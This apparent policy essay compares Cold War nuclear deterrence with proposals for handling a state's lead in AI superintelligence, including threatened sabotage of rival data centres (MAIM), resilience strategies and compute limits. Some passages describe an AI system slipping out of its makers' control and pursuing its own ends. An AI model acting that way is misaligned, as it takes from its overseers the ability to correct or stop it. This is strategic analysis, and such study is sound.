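# Deterrence and mutual vulnerability applied to artificial superintelligence: can states stabilise a dangerous AI lead?

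## Nuclear deterrence and the fear of an AI lead

Artificial superintelligence means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, and researchers disagree about how soon anyone could. Strategists have begun to ask what would happen if one state came close to building it well ahead of its rivals. Those rivals might expect to lose their independence permanently, or to die in an AI accident they did not cause, and they might attack while an attack could still prevent either outcome.

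The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger during the Cold War, when each feared that the other would find a way to destroy it and escape unharmed. They avoided nuclear war, and many people credit deterrence. Several proposals for managing advanced AI borrow from that experience. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, justifies the borrowing on the grounds that strategic studies has no other body of thought as rich on mutual vulnerability and the control of escalation. The same essay calls the analogy imperfect, and much of the argument about AI is about where it fails.

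### How deterrence works

To deter a state is to bring it to decide against something it is able to do. Schaub (2009) describes the decision as a comparison between the expected value of defying a threat and the expected value of complying with it. In symbols, let *p* be the chance that an attack succeeds, *B* the gain from success, *C* the cost of attacking (retaliation included) and *V* the value of not attacking at all. An attack looks worthwhile when

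*pB* − *C* > *V*.

Deterrence by denial works on *p* by making the attack likely to fail. Deterrence by punishment works on *C* by making the attacker suffer afterwards, even though the attack may well succeed. Swan's *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity* uses car theft to explain denial. An anti-theft device makes the thief likely to leave with nothing, so he tries another car. A prison sentence is punishment, since it doesn't make the car any harder to steal.

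A government that wants to protect a small ally from invasion can station enough troops there to stop the invaders at the border, which is denial, or threaten to bomb the invader's ports and bases, which is punishment. *What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND Corporation study for the US Army, reports that some classic theorists thought denial more persuasive. An attacker can see the troops, but it has to guess whether the defender intends to carry out a threat of punishment, knowing that doing so could bring a wider war on the defender too.

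Deterrence also depends on *V*, the value a state places on peace. Suppose *B* is 100, *p* is 0.6 and *C* is 40, so that attacking is worth 20. A state that values peace at 30 does not attack. If it comes to believe that peace will end in its own subjection, and now values peace at −50, it attacks even though the threat against it has not changed. Mazarr and colleagues found something like this in the historical record. They examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, four of them in more depth, and concluded that aggressors act from desperation more often than from opportunism. Weakly motivated states were easy to deter, but extremely fearful ones could be impossible to deter. The sample is small, the coding depends on the researchers' own reading of the history, and all the cases concern conventional attacks on third countries. Still,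 the finding gives a reason to doubt that a large enough threat will always deter an attack.

### From monopoly to mutual vulnerability

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in New Mexico in July 1945 and was the only country with one for four years. The Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, American intelligence analysts had not expected a Soviet test so soon. The US Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission helped detect the test, and Truman (1949) announced it to the public on 23 September in *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test*.

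In *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), the RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued against the common belief that two nuclear powers would deter each other automatically. A surprise attack could destroy a country's bombs before it used them, so he argued that deterrence depends on the ability to strike second, not on the number of bombs each side has. A journalist had claimed that ten obsolete bombers carrying hydrogen bombs would be enough to deter an enemy with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even if the defender spread the bombers over ten sites and put them in very strong shelters, each would have about a one in a million chance of surviving the attack on it.

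He described six hurdles that a retaliatory force had to clear. It had to run safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the enemy's attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. An attacker could study all six and focus on the one the force was least able to clear.

Missile submarines did much to solve the problem of survival because an enemy could not easily find and destroy them. The first American one to go on patrol, the USS *George Washington*, set out on 15 November 1960 with 16 Polaris missiles (Early, *Navy Commemorates 50th Anniversary Of First SSBN Deterrent Patrol*, 2010). By September 1967, when the defence secretary Robert McNamara set out the US position in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), the United States had 41 such submarines with 656 missile launchers, another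 1,000 launchers underground and about 600 long-range bombers.

McNamara defined the aim as "assured destruction", meaning the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on any aggressor even after absorbing a surprise first strike. The forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons. Four hundred of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would have killed over a third of its population and destroyed half its industry. On those figures, the alert force could have lost four-fifths of its weapons and still done that damage, which is what a second-strike capability means in practice.

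The Soviet Union wanted the same protection. In *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara cited new Soviet missiles in hardened and dispersed silos as a sign that Moscow worried about an American first strike, and he advised the president to plan with that worry in mind. Once each side could destroy the other even after being hit first, they had reached what strategists call mutual assured destruction (MAD).

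### Why both sides gave up defending themselves

Under MAD, a defence against missiles can make war more likely, which strikes most people as perverse. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and one of them builds 100 interceptors. These are nearly useless against a full attack. But if their owner strikes first and destroys 900 of the enemy's missiles on the ground, only 100 are left to fire back, and the interceptors have a chance of stopping them. In a crisis, the side with the defence therefore has a reason to shoot first. The other side can see this, so it has a reason to shoot before then, or at least to build many more missiles.

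McNamara tried to explain this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. Three months later, McNamara argued in a public speech that a heavy American defence would push the Soviets to add enough offensive weapons to cancel it out (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967). He announced an American missile defence in the same speech, so the argument did not settle the matter even for him.

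Five years later, the two governments wrote the idea into law. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), usually called the ABM Treaty, each agreed not to build a missile defence of its national territory. Each could keep two small sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut the two sites to one. 100 interceptors could not protect a country against an arsenal like the one McNamara had described, with over 1,600 missile launchers. This limit was deliberate, and the official commentary published with the treaty explains that it left each country's retaliatory missiles unchallenged.

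Each party also promised not to interfere with the other's means of observation or deliberately hide anything from them, so that the two could check on each other. A state could withdraw on six months' notice if it judged that its supreme interests were in jeopardy. Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)* records that President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 and that the United States left on 13 June 2002. The withdrawal clause allowed one government to end a policy of shared vulnerability that had lasted thirty years.

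It is hard to know how much nuclear deterrence contributed to the long peace, because a war that never happened leaves no record of what prevented it. Wohlstetter expected that at some points in the 1960s the United States might be unable to deter an attack. No attack came, perhaps because the submarines arrived in time or perhaps because Soviet leaders never meant to attack, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone.

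Deterrence also did not prevent the two countries from coming close to nuclear war in October 1962, over Soviet missiles in Cuba, when both already had nuclear forces able to do terrible damage. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent in every year from 1949 to 2026, the chance of avoiding one for all 77 years would have been about 46 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore compatible with a stable system, but also with a fairly dangerous one that has not failed yet. Anyone who proposes MAD as a model for AI has to take the second possibility into account.

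### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

Deterrence leaves the other side a choice, which an attack that destroys its weapons or projects takes away. A state might launch such an attack for two different reasons. A pre-emptive strike answers an attack that the state believes is imminent, for example because the enemy's bombers are fuelling. A preventive strike aims to stop a more distant shift in power. The enemy may have no plan to attack, but it is growing stronger, and the state thinks war now is better than war or surrender in ten years' time. A RAND paper on deterrence lists "preempt" and "prevent" as separate strategies because of this difference.

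Writing about AI often blurs the distinction between preventive and preemptive attacks. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), by an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, did more than any other paper to bring nuclear deterrence into the debate. It uses both "preventive sabotage" and "preemptive attack" for action against AI projects, though most of what it discusses is preventive by the usual definitions. When a data centre is training an AI system, rival states fear what its owner could do with the result months or years later, rather than an imminent attack. The decision to strike is therefore harder, because the attacker has to act on a forecast. *V* also becomes central, because states consider preventive war when they expect peace to go badly for them.

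### What rivals would fear

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI at about human level across most tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. Some authors worry about a lead in AGI and others about a lead in superintelligence, and a claim about one need not hold for the other. "Compute" means the specialised chips, and the data centres full of them, on which developers train and run AI systems. Chips are physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped and housed, so states can hope to count or destroy them.

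Of the paths from AGI to superintelligence, the one that most alarms Hendrycks and colleagues is what they call an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AIs designs the next generation without human researchers. In their example, an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed is copied 10,000 times, providing the raw labour of a million researchers working around the clock. Experiments would still need chips and time, so progress would not speed up a millionfold, but even a tenfold gain would fit a decade of AI development into a year. A lead of some months at the start might then become a gap that no rival could close. Whether it did would depend on how large the gain was and how long it lasted, which nobody has been able to measure because the process has not yet happened.

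Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that sees a rival about to start down this path faces a threat to its survival whether the attempt succeeds or fails.

In one scenario, the rival succeeds in building superintelligence and keeps control of it. It might gain only "subnuclear dominance", enough to subdue others without upsetting nuclear deterrence. Or it might gain a "strategic monopoly", a lead large enough to overcome even nuclear-armed opponents, for instance by finding their submarines or stopping their missiles. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 ended because the Soviet Union could build its own bomb, but the holder of a strategic monopoly could stop its rivals from catching up.

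In the other case, the rival builds the system and then loses control of it. The AI pursues ends that its makers did not choose, and other countries are in danger too. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is the likely result of a recursion run at full speed with present safeguards, a strong claim that many would dispute. They fear that governments in a race would take the risk anyway. By their account, the physicist Arthur Compton was asked before the first atomic test what chance of igniting the atmosphere would be acceptable, and he put the limit at three in a million. They can imagine officials in an AI race accepting a chance of disaster above one in ten if the alternative were losing to an enemy. The Modern War Institute essay finds no nuclear equivalent to this loss of control, because a nuclear weapon has no aims of its own and the danger lay in what people might do with it.

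If a state shows that its AI is safe and obedient, other states can worry less about an accident, but they have more reason to fear conquest, because an obedient superintelligence is a more useful weapon. Better engineering alone therefore cannot fully reassure them. They would also need reason to believe that the leading state will not use its advantage, or some means of stopping it from gaining one.

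There are four proposed responses to a dangerous AI lead. States could deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, an arrangement that Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They could make themselves harder to overwhelm, so that a rival's lead frightens them less, and practise restraint towards each other while they do so. They could agree to limit the computing power that anyone may use for AI, and enforce the limit before any project comes close to being dangerous. Or the leading state could try to keep its lead, holding force in reserve against a rival that threatens to overtake it.

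## The case for deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed MAIM in *Superintelligence Strategy*, released in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. The strategy's other two parts are about keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and about American competitiveness.

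Hendrycks chose the name MAIM largely as an allusion to MAD, as he explains in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025). Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM it threatens to disable a rival's project before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the idea in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, comparing it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

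### The argument

The case for MAIM has five steps:

1. A state that reached superintelligence well ahead of the others might gain a decisive advantage over them.
2. Its rivals could not rely on its promise to use that advantage peacefully, or on its ability to control what it had built.
3. Rivals can disable AI projects, because such projects depend on large, visible and poorly protected facilities.
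4. Rivals will therefore threaten to disable any project that frightens them enough, and will carry out the threat if they have to.
5. A state that expects this has little to gain from a bid for dominance, so it does not make one.

Hendrycks and Khoja base the claim about a decisive advantage mainly on the pace of invention. They argue that the only state with superintelligence could design and field new weapons faster than others could counter them, so the claim does not depend on any one weapon.

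Critics reply that the United States and China have been only months apart in AI, a gap that seems too small for either to dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an intelligence recursion could widen it. If a rival is six months behind when the leader starts a recursion that runs at ten times the normal pace, the leader will be ahead by five years of normal progress when the rival starts its own. Governments would have to decide what to do before they knew whether a recursion would run that fast, so the argument holds as long as they think it might.

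The leader could not easily reassure its rivals. In Hendrycks and Khoja's example, an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not calm Russia's fears. Even America's allies would have grounds to object to a recursion, because they would fear a loss of control.

AI projects are also unusually good targets. They need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centres so large and hot that their owners can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could delay the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja are describing AI development as of September 2025. They expect fixing these weaknesses to take a lot of time and money, but they don't say it is impossible.

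It is more doubtful whether governments would make the threat. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that most people now see training an AI as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as an outrage. Leaders might also be too unsure about superintelligence to risk a war over it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies spy on rivals, and cyber commands prepare attacks on them, even when the stakes are low. This is good evidence that states would prepare an attack, but weaker evidence that a head of government would order one.

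In the final step, the threat is supposed to deter a bid for dominance. The inequality for attacks, *pB* − *C* > *V*, also applies to this bid. Here *p* is the chance that the project reaches superintelligence before anyone stops it, *B* is the value of dominance, *C* is the cost of trying and *V* is the value of not trying. If *B* is 100, *C* is 10 and *V* is 20, the bid is worthwhile only if *p* is above 0.3. If three rivals each have an independent, even chance of stopping the project, *p* is one in eight and the bid is not worth making. But independence is a generous assumption, because one good defence might defeat all three rivals at once. *p* could then be as high as 0.5, which would make the bid worthwhile.

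Sabotage mostly affects *p*, which makes MAIM a kind of deterrence by denial and leaves it open to an objection. Iskander Rehman, a political scientist at RAND, and his colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that tries has to protect its project with resources that could have gone into research. If it also refuses to negotiate while its rivals move from mild interference to stronger measures, it shows them that its intentions are hostile, which makes it easier for them to justify going further.

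They add that a threat aimed specifically at recursion might steer a determined state towards less dangerous methods, though they doubt that any state would press on regardless of the consequences. This claim is weaker than the original one, because a threat that only makes a bid slower and safer may still be useful but does not deter the bid.

Wildeford and Delaney reconstruct the reasoning differently, with the United States in the lead and China behind. In their version, China would rather risk war than accept American domination, and the United States would rather give up some AI development than fight China, so both settle for going slower. The leader holds back because it fears a war, whereas in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's version it holds back because it expects the project to fail. If sabotage proved unreliable, fear of war could still restrain the leader, but only if it believed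 its rival would fight.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a series of hostile acts ranked from mildest to gravest. Hendrycks and colleagues describe one for action against AI projects and call the attacks it includes "maiming attacks".

The lowest rung is espionage, by which a state finds out what its rival is building and how far along it is. Above it is covert sabotage, in which insiders or hackers make the project fail or perform badly. If this doesn't work, the state can disrupt the project with an overt cyberattack. Physical strikes on data centres come next. Hendrycks and colleagues think these would probably be unnecessary, and in the podcast Hendrycks calls them "pretty needless". At the top of the ladder are broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks targets unrelated to AI.

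Having options short of a missile strike makes the threat easier to believe. A government whose only option was a missile strike might well do nothing, and its rivals would know it. Limited options might also prevent a war. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it no longer had any hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

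Stealing a rival's model is hard to place on the ladder. A defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that theft is arguably a maiming attack too, because it narrows the gap between the two states. This might calm a state that fears domination, but it would not help one that fears losing control of AI, since two governments would then have the dangerous system.

Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can work even when the victim can't tell who attacked it, because the prospect of sabotage is discouraging no matter who is behind it. They also want states to gradually escalate their interference to show a rival that they are increasingly alarmed and willing to go further. Covert sabotage is badly suited to this because, if it stays hidden, the victim may blame a software fault and carry on. To send a message, the attacker has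 to reveal that an attack took place, and probably who was behind it, which brings back the risk of retaliation that secrecy was supposed to avoid.

### Why the authors think MAIM is already the default

Hendrycks and colleagues say that states are already in MAIM and don't need to create it. Any state that bids for dominance has to assume that a rival will disable its project before it is finished, and one sufficiently frightened rival is enough. The states only have to recognise that they are in this situation, and they don't need a treaty.

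A government could try to protect its data centres from missiles by burying them. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, building underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface and would cost several hundred billion dollars in total. If a surface site took two years to build, a buried one would take six to ten.

The delay from building underground seems a bigger obstacle than the price. A government that expected permanent supremacy might well pay a few hundred billion dollars for it. But a project that starts several years late could lose to a rival that built above ground. The long construction period would also give other states time to notice the site and sabotage it, or to threaten something else that the builder values. Building underground also does not protect a project from hackers or disloyal employees.

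Stronger information security could in principle stop the hackers and the insiders, but Hendrycks doubts that American companies could secure themselves against a superpower. In the Frazier and colleagues interview, he says that at least a tenth of the top researchers at these companies are Chinese nationals, whom Beijing could pressure through their families at home. He does not claim that these researchers are spies, but he argues that the companies would lose much of their talent if they dismissed them or made everyone work under government secrecy rules. He also thinks that tightening security this much would take many years and make rivals more nervous.

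These are reasonable arguments against full fortification, but a state has cheaper ways to protect itself. The same defender of MAIM concedes that a state could spread its computing power over many sites, hide its progress, or threaten all-out retaliation for any maiming attack. The defender calls this last option "effective hardening" and considers it plausible but destabilising. A nuclear power could make such a threat quickly and without building anything, although its rivals might not believe it.

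### Keeping AI projects vulnerable

*Superintelligence Strategy* therefore doesn't assume that the default will last on its own. It recommends deliberate measures to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, most of them taken from the Cold War.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes that states spell out the escalation ladder in advance, as nuclear rivals once mapped the steps that could lead to a launch. If everyone knows that a cyberattack on an AI project is a limited response to that project, the victim is less likely to mistake it for the start of a general war. Hendrycks, a co-author, also wants the United States to improve its espionage and cyber capabilities so that its threats are credible without missiles. Deterrence does not work against terrorist groups or reckless regimes that don't respond to threats, so the strategy also depends on preventing them from getting large numbers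 of AI chips.

Another recommendation is to build large data centres far from cities. This follows city avoidance, the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of populations. Hendrycks wants to keep mutual AI malfunction from becoming what he calls "mutually assured human destruction". Remote sites would save lives if an attack came. They would also make an attack easier to order, because a government that hesitates to cut off a city's electricity may hesitate less to attack an isolated compound in the desert. Whether this is an advantage depends on which is the greater worry, that nobody will believe the threats or that states will attack too readily.

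States would also agree not to fortify their AI projects, a rule modelled on the ABM Treaty's limits on missile defence. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that even a rumour of a secret, well-protected site could alarm rivals, who might conclude that they had to act before it opened. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney notes that one state could impose this rule without an agreement, by threatening to maim any project that tries to build a large data centre underground.

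Other measures do need cooperation. From outside, a data centre that runs public chatbots can look like one used to design the next generation of AI, and a frightened state might attack both. Hendrycks and colleagues want enough transparency for rivals to tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. Their model is the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, under which members let one another fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. They think the threat of sabotage would help, since a state that wants its data centres left alone has a reason to let inspectors in. They also hope AI systems could one day inspect sites and report only whether they follow the rules, without revealing their secrets.

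A final option is a joint off-switch, which would let states shut down a dangerous project by an agreed mechanism instead of an attack. This has no close precedent in the Cold War. The superpowers limited their defences and allowed some inspections, but neither gave the other a way to switch off its missiles. A state that accepted such a switch would also have to trust its rival not to use it to win an ordinary commercial or military contest.

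Under these measures, a leading state would deliberately stay exposed to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish minimal forms of MAIM, which need no new treaties, from more stable forms that include verification and enforcement. A state could start on a minimal form at once, relying on its own spies and hackers. The more stable forms require rivals to agree on a great deal while threatening to sabotage each other.

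### How the standoff is meant to end

MAIM leaves room for states to build superintelligence eventually. In the conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that ordinary AI spreads through the economy and makes countries richer, which gives governments more to lose from conflict and improves relations between them. Several states could then jointly supervise a slow intelligence recursion, accept only a low risk, and negotiate in advance how to share the benefits. Hendrycks says in the podcast that this would come "much later on".

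Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM only has to hold off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to deterrence they can verify. They think the threat of sabotage would push states towards this, because rivals would rather have a clear view of each other's projects, and some leverage over them, than an all-out race.

This is the least developed part of the proposal. Someone would have to decide when the risk of a recursion had become low enough to proceed, and a government that was falling behind economically might want to proceed sooner than others. Better relations between the great powers would make the decision easier, but growing wealth does not always improve relations. If AI made one country rich much faster than its rivals, the rivals might become more fearful.

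### Why not a voluntary halt or a single national project?

Hendrycks and colleagues developed MAIM partly because they thought the existing strategies were worse. They dismiss leaving AI developers entirely unrestricted as no national security strategy at all. They give more attention to two proposals whose advocates take the danger seriously.

Under a voluntary moratorium, the major powers would pause when their AI systems crossed some threshold of danger, for example in hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues object that armed forces want these same abilities, so a military would have most reason to continue just when it was supposed to pause. Without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret, and a state that broke its promise would face no penalty unless there was a threat of force. Hendrycks and Khoja add that wary rivals are unlikely to accept a halt unless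 they can detect and stop violations.

The objection applies to an unenforced halt, but it is much weaker against a limit with inspections and penalties. The fuller form of MAIM comes close to such a limit, because rivals agree that nobody may start a fast recursion, have inspectors in each other's data centres and know what will happen to a violator. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how early the limit should apply and whether agreement or threat should come first.

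The other proposal is for one state to win the race to superintelligence. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a vast compound in the American desert, filled with chips and leading researchers, with the stated goal of gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They argue that China would respond before the project succeeded.

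The United States could not hide it either. Hendrycks says that satellites would see a trillion-dollar data centre, and that people would notice if several hundred top researchers disappeared. He also argues in the podcast that American and Chinese AI had become so close that the United States could no longer assume a substantial lead.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also reject a race, partly because, in their view, China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence. They think an American push for it could start the race that its supporters believe is already under way, and they advise the United States to put AI safety first, both alone and with others. Their policy is gentler than threatening sabotage, but they share the view behind MAIM that a bid for monopoly would make the country less secure.

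### A prediction or a recommendation?

Wildeford and Delaney complain that they can't tell whether *Superintelligence Strategy* is predicting that states will behave in this way or recommending that they should. The paper supports both readings, since its claim that MAIM is the default is a prediction and its list of measures for maintaining MAIM is advice. In an appendix, the paper denies that it advocates attacking rival AI projects. Yet the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety has published a statement that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

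The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney admits that the paper "could have been clearer" on this, and separates the two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple large AI projects, and have a motive to do so when a rival gets far ahead or seems likely to lose control. The normative claim is that states should preserve this vulnerability even if technology erodes it, for example if AI developers come to need less concentrated computing power. States might then agree to keep their chips in a few large sites even though they no longer had to.

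Hendrycks also told his interviewer that he was describing where the world might be later, not claiming that China was already discussing such attacks. So "default" refers to what states would do once they took superintelligence seriously. This makes the claim hard to test, because a lack of threats today could mean either that the claim is wrong or that governments do not yet take superintelligence seriously.

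The advice also depends on the prediction more than this separation suggests. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that many complaints about MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence. In their view, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would tempt frightened states to attack with or without a written strategy. If they are right, a clear escalation ladder and some inspections would be better than attacks without any rules.

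Hendrycks and Khoja want officials to understand that a bid for dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, and they expect norms to become more accepting of sabotage in self-defence. If most governments would otherwise have left their rivals' data centres alone, persuading them that such a bid can be an act of war could create the danger that MAIM is supposed to manage.

Rendall and colleagues, who still cite the March 2025 paper for MAIM in October 2026, argue that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. This makes the more pessimistic prediction worth taking seriously. Governments with such fears would have good reason to want an agreed escalation ladder, but they would also be more likely to mistake a limited cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a war.

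## The cases for resilience and for an earlier limit

Some of MAIM's critics also fear that a race to superintelligence could end in war or catastrophe, but they don't want governments to threaten one another's AI projects to prevent it. Several analysts at RAND would rather make states resilient enough to withstand a rival's lead, so that no state feels forced to attack. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, would stop AI development well before anyone has a dangerous lead.

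### Restraint, assurance and resilience

Michael Mazarr, first author of the RAND study of 39 deterrence cases, joined Rehman in criticising MAIM. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that MAIM inverts Cold War logic. In his view, MAD kept the peace because neither superpower could strike first without facing retaliation, whereas under MAIM states would be permanently ready to strike first.

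MAD combined exposed cities with protected missiles, and each camp has adopted one half of that arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues would keep AI projects exposed, as the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed. Mazarr would protect them, as submarines protected missiles. Neither comparison fits a data centre very well. Its owner wants it to survive an attack, as a missile should, but it might also produce a way to escape retaliation altogether, which would make protecting it more like building a missile defence. A rival's reaction to a well-protected data centre will depend on what the rival thinks the AI inside can do.

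Under Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would be more open about their intentions, cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest a plan to subjugate anyone. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and he treats the promises as a base for further agreements. The United States would also work much harder to find out what rivals' AI can do and keep investing in its own AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

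The most important part of Mazarr's plan is resilience, both in the AI industry and in society as a whole. To protect the industry, a government would hide, disperse and harden AI facilities, defend them actively and build spare capacity. To protect society, it would strengthen cybersecurity and infrastructure, train the public, and practise running essential services when some systems have failed. Mazarr also includes work on keeping AI systems under human control, and he wants states to keep many ways of retaliating so that no attacker could expect to escape punishment.

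He is confident in these measures because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields. Even a brilliant AI would struggle to predict complicated systems such as living organisms, and people would still need years to validate its discoveries and manufacture its inventions. If he is right, no single moment would give one state complete dominance. The more likely dangers would be separate and smaller, such as an engineered pathogen, an attack on the power grid or an AI system that slips out of control, and destroying a rival's data centres would do little about most of them.

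Mazarr recognises that governments' beliefs matter as much as the facts. He reports that most accounts of Chinese thinking describe a gradual competition in which putting AI to use counts as much as building the best model, so neither government currently seems to expect a sudden defeat. He allows that this could change if governments saw a clear threshold approaching. His plan therefore works best while governments share his forecast, and a government that stopped believing it might no longer see a reason for restraint.

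Another problem with restraint is that the race to AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma, according to a RAND study that the organisation reported on in December 2025. Each side would then do better by racing, whatever the other did, although both would be better off if both slowed down. This is a bigger problem for a pause than for Mazarr's promise, because a government can keep building AI while refraining from attacking anyone else's. But he also advises the United States to keep up, and if China follows the same advice, the two will still be racing.

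### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND analysts Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply this idea to the arrival of AGI. They think an all-out race endangers the United States because everyone in it expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. Their strategy is meant to help the United States avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and keep its options open afterwards, not to win the race or slow it down.

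The anonymous *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a blog critique of Rideout, summarises Rideout's case against sprinting to AGI. A sprint makes sense only if the United States gets there first, the benefits come quickly, rivals don't attack beforehand, the advantage lasts, and society copes with the disruption. If each condition independently had an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be only about one in three.

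Rideout has two main parts. The United States would make its AI industry harder to cripple and learn to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons quickly. Mueller worked out much of the first part in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). An attacker could go after laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power supplies, the AI models themselves, or the researchers and investors. Protecting buildings from missiles, software from hackers and employees from bribery requires very different defences. A state can intercept attacks, conceal targets, harden them, or build enough duplicate capacity, some of it in allied countries, that no single loss is crippling. Mueller thinks the American industry is already hard to cripple because it is large and varied.

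For the second part, according to *Analytical Evaluation Report*, Frelinger and Mueller propose a Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI. The centre would look for dangerous military uses of AI, which might be easier to recognise than the moment a rival reaches AGI. The anonymous critic thinks Frelinger and Mueller have not defended this distinction well enough. It seems reasonable to me for physical weapons, which a rival can test in secret but must eventually take out of the laboratory, but doubtful for cyberattacks.

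Frelinger and Mueller say they drew inspiration from the developments that stabilised the superpowers' nuclear rivalry. The closest parallels are hardened and dispersed silos and missile submarines, which made a surprise attack pointless without stopping either side from improving its weapons. Wohlstetter's six hurdles are also a Cold War parallel to the search for countermeasures to new weapons, because a force that could clear them all one year might fail the next if the enemy found a new method of attack.

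The inequality for attacks, *pB* − *C* > *V*, shows why the strategy needs both parts. The frightened state in the earlier example values peace at −50 and an attack at 20. If the target protects its AI industry well enough to cut *p* from 0.6 to 0.3, the attack is worth −10, which is still better than −50, so protection alone does not deter a state this desperate. But if the state also comes to believe that it can survive its rival's head start, and now values peace at 0, it has no reason to attack.

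However, *p* and *V* belong to the same state, while the two parts of Rideout affect different states. American protection lowers China's *p*, but American countermeasures raise America's own *V* and do nothing to make China feel safer. Both sides would lose their motive to strike only if China built its own resilience or the United States reassured China.

Mueller acknowledged this tension in his earlier chapter, writing that "One cannot maximize both protection to deter and vulnerability to reassure." He also pointed out that spare capacity and better defences give a state little new offensive power, so they should alarm a rival less than new missiles would. The anonymous critic warns that Beijing could still see these measures as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mueller advised the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war, but noted that AI companies have strong reasons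 to do so because it attracts investment.

There is some evidence that beliefs about a first-mover advantage affect policy. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe RAND exercises in which participants advised the US government after a simulated breakthrough in AI. Those who thought AGI would give its first owner an advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's usual procedures. A president might act differently, and people who like aggressive policies may also be quicker to believe in a decisive advantage. Still, the result is what Frelinger and Mueller would expect. Participants in another exercise from the same series, on a "robot insurgency", considered it crucial to build resilience before the crisis began (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, in *Infinite Potential*).

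### Resilience as a way to compete

Governments may be reluctant to pay for protection against a war that might never happen. Brian Jackson, another RAND analyst, gives them a more selfish reason to pay for it. He argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026) that a country good at absorbing AI-caused disruption can overtake one that reached advanced AI first.

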